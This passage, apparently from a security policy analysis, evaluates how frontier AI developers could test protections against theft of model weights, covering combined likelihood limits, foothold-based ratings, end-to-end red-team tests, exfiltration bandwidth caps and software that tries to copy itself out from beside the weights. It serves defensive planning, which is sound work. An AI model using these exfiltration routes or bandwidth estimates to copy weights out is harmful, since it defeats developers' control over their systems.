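| Add a barrier to every route that 40% of attackers get through | 9.0% |

No single repair meets the combined limit, even if it removes a step altogether, but an imperfect barrier does because every route has to pass through it. A developer that ranked the steps separately would probably try to fix the easiest ones first, while one working to a combined limit would spend money on stages that many routes share.

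Limits on how fast data can leave the system are one such barrier. RAND suggests a hardware limit for SL4 of about 5% of the weights' size per year. Copying the complete files over the network would then take 20 years. But a thief may need only a compressed version or part of the model, and RAND advises assuming that the useful amount is at least ten times smaller than the files. Copying a tenth of the files would take only two years. That is longer than the one year RAND gives an OC4 operation, but an OC5 operation can last several years.

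These barriers can reduce productivity substantially. Thiergart and colleagues say that their limit may make it infeasible to train one model across distant sites, because large transfers would have to go on encrypted physical media. Anthropic's *Previous goals* records that in May 2026 the company doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure the effect on productivity, though these lacked matching physical security, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

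Whether a developer meets the limit would also depend on rough estimates. In the four-route example, the combined likelihood could be anywhere from 9% to 30% when nothing was known about dependence between alternatives, so the developer would pass at 9% and fail at 30%. It would have an incentive to choose favourable assumptions or leave out routes that raise the estimate. An outside reviewer should therefore check the list of routes, and if a developer can't narrow the range, the top of the range should have to fall within the limit.

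### Ratings that start from a foothold

A smaller change would keep the table but add ratings for attackers who already have a common foothold, such as an ordinary employee's account. This would better match RAND's advice to assume unexpected access.

Suppose an OC3 operation has a 25% chance of getting an agent near the servers, and an agent there has a 60% chance of succeeding with a side-channel attack. If this is the only way to carry out the attack, the overall chance of success is 15%, a rating of 1. Once an agent is near the servers, the chance is 60%, on the border between ratings of 3 and 4. A rule that used the rating for an agent already in place would make protection against side channels part of SL3.

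Rating all 38 vectors for all five classes would take another 190 judgements for each foothold, while rating only OC3 on the nine vectors that the present rule leaves out would take nine. A larger problem could be that, because many vectors become feasible for someone who is already inside, the new rule would move expensive SL4 measures into SL3 until the two levels were hard to tell apart. To prevent this, the rule could count only footholds that the class has a reasonable chance of gaining.

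Foothold ratings would still not give a combined likelihood, because they would show how access changes each vector but not how vectors share causes or how many chances the attacker gets. They are most useful for deciding which security measures a level should require. A combined limit is better for deciding whether a particular developer has reached that level.

### End-to-end tests

A developer could instead have testers start from outside the company and try to take a harmless substitute for the weights. The results would reflect even dependences that no expert had thought of, but the testers would need to make many attempts. If an attack had a 10% chance of success, 29 independent attempts would all fail just under 5% of the time, so a developer would need about 29 failures in a row for reasonable evidence that the chance is below 10%.

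If every attempt used the full budget of the class it imitated, 29 attempts would cost up to $29 million for OC3, $290 million for OC4 and $29 billion for OC5. A frontier developer might be able to afford the OC3 attempts, although finding enough skilled teams would be difficult. It could not afford the OC5 attempts. The developer would also have to repeat some of the tests whenever it changed its systems.

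Testing takes less work if testers start from a foothold. Fourteen failures in a row would be reasonable evidence that attackers with that foothold succeed less than 20% of the time. If experts put the chance of gaining the foothold at 44%, as in the four-route example, the chance of gaining it and then succeeding would be below 9%. This assumes the testers are as capable as the attackers, and it covers only routes that pass through the foothold.

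Some parts of a route are easy to test repeatedly. For SL4, RAND recommends that software placed beside the weights continually try to copy itself and contact a computer on the internet. If it succeeded, it would reveal a way out that every intruder inside might use. Repeated failures would be weaker evidence, because the software tries only the methods its developers gave it.

| Change | What it adds | Main cost | Best use |
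|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on combined likelihood | A total across the known routes | Rough estimates that a developer could manipulate | Deciding whether a developer has reached a level |
| Ratings given a foothold | The effect of access on later vectors | More expert judgements, and expensive measures at lower levels | Deciding which measures belong at a level |
| End-to-end tests | Dependences that nobody listed | Many realistic attempts | Checking estimates, especially up to OC3 |

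For SL3, a developer could reasonably use all three, using tests that start from a foothold to check the estimates behind the limit. For SL5, full-scale tests are too expensive, and experts disagree too much for a precise figure to mean much. The developer would have to rely more on barriers that every known route must pass, and test each barrier as if the attacker had already defeated the others.
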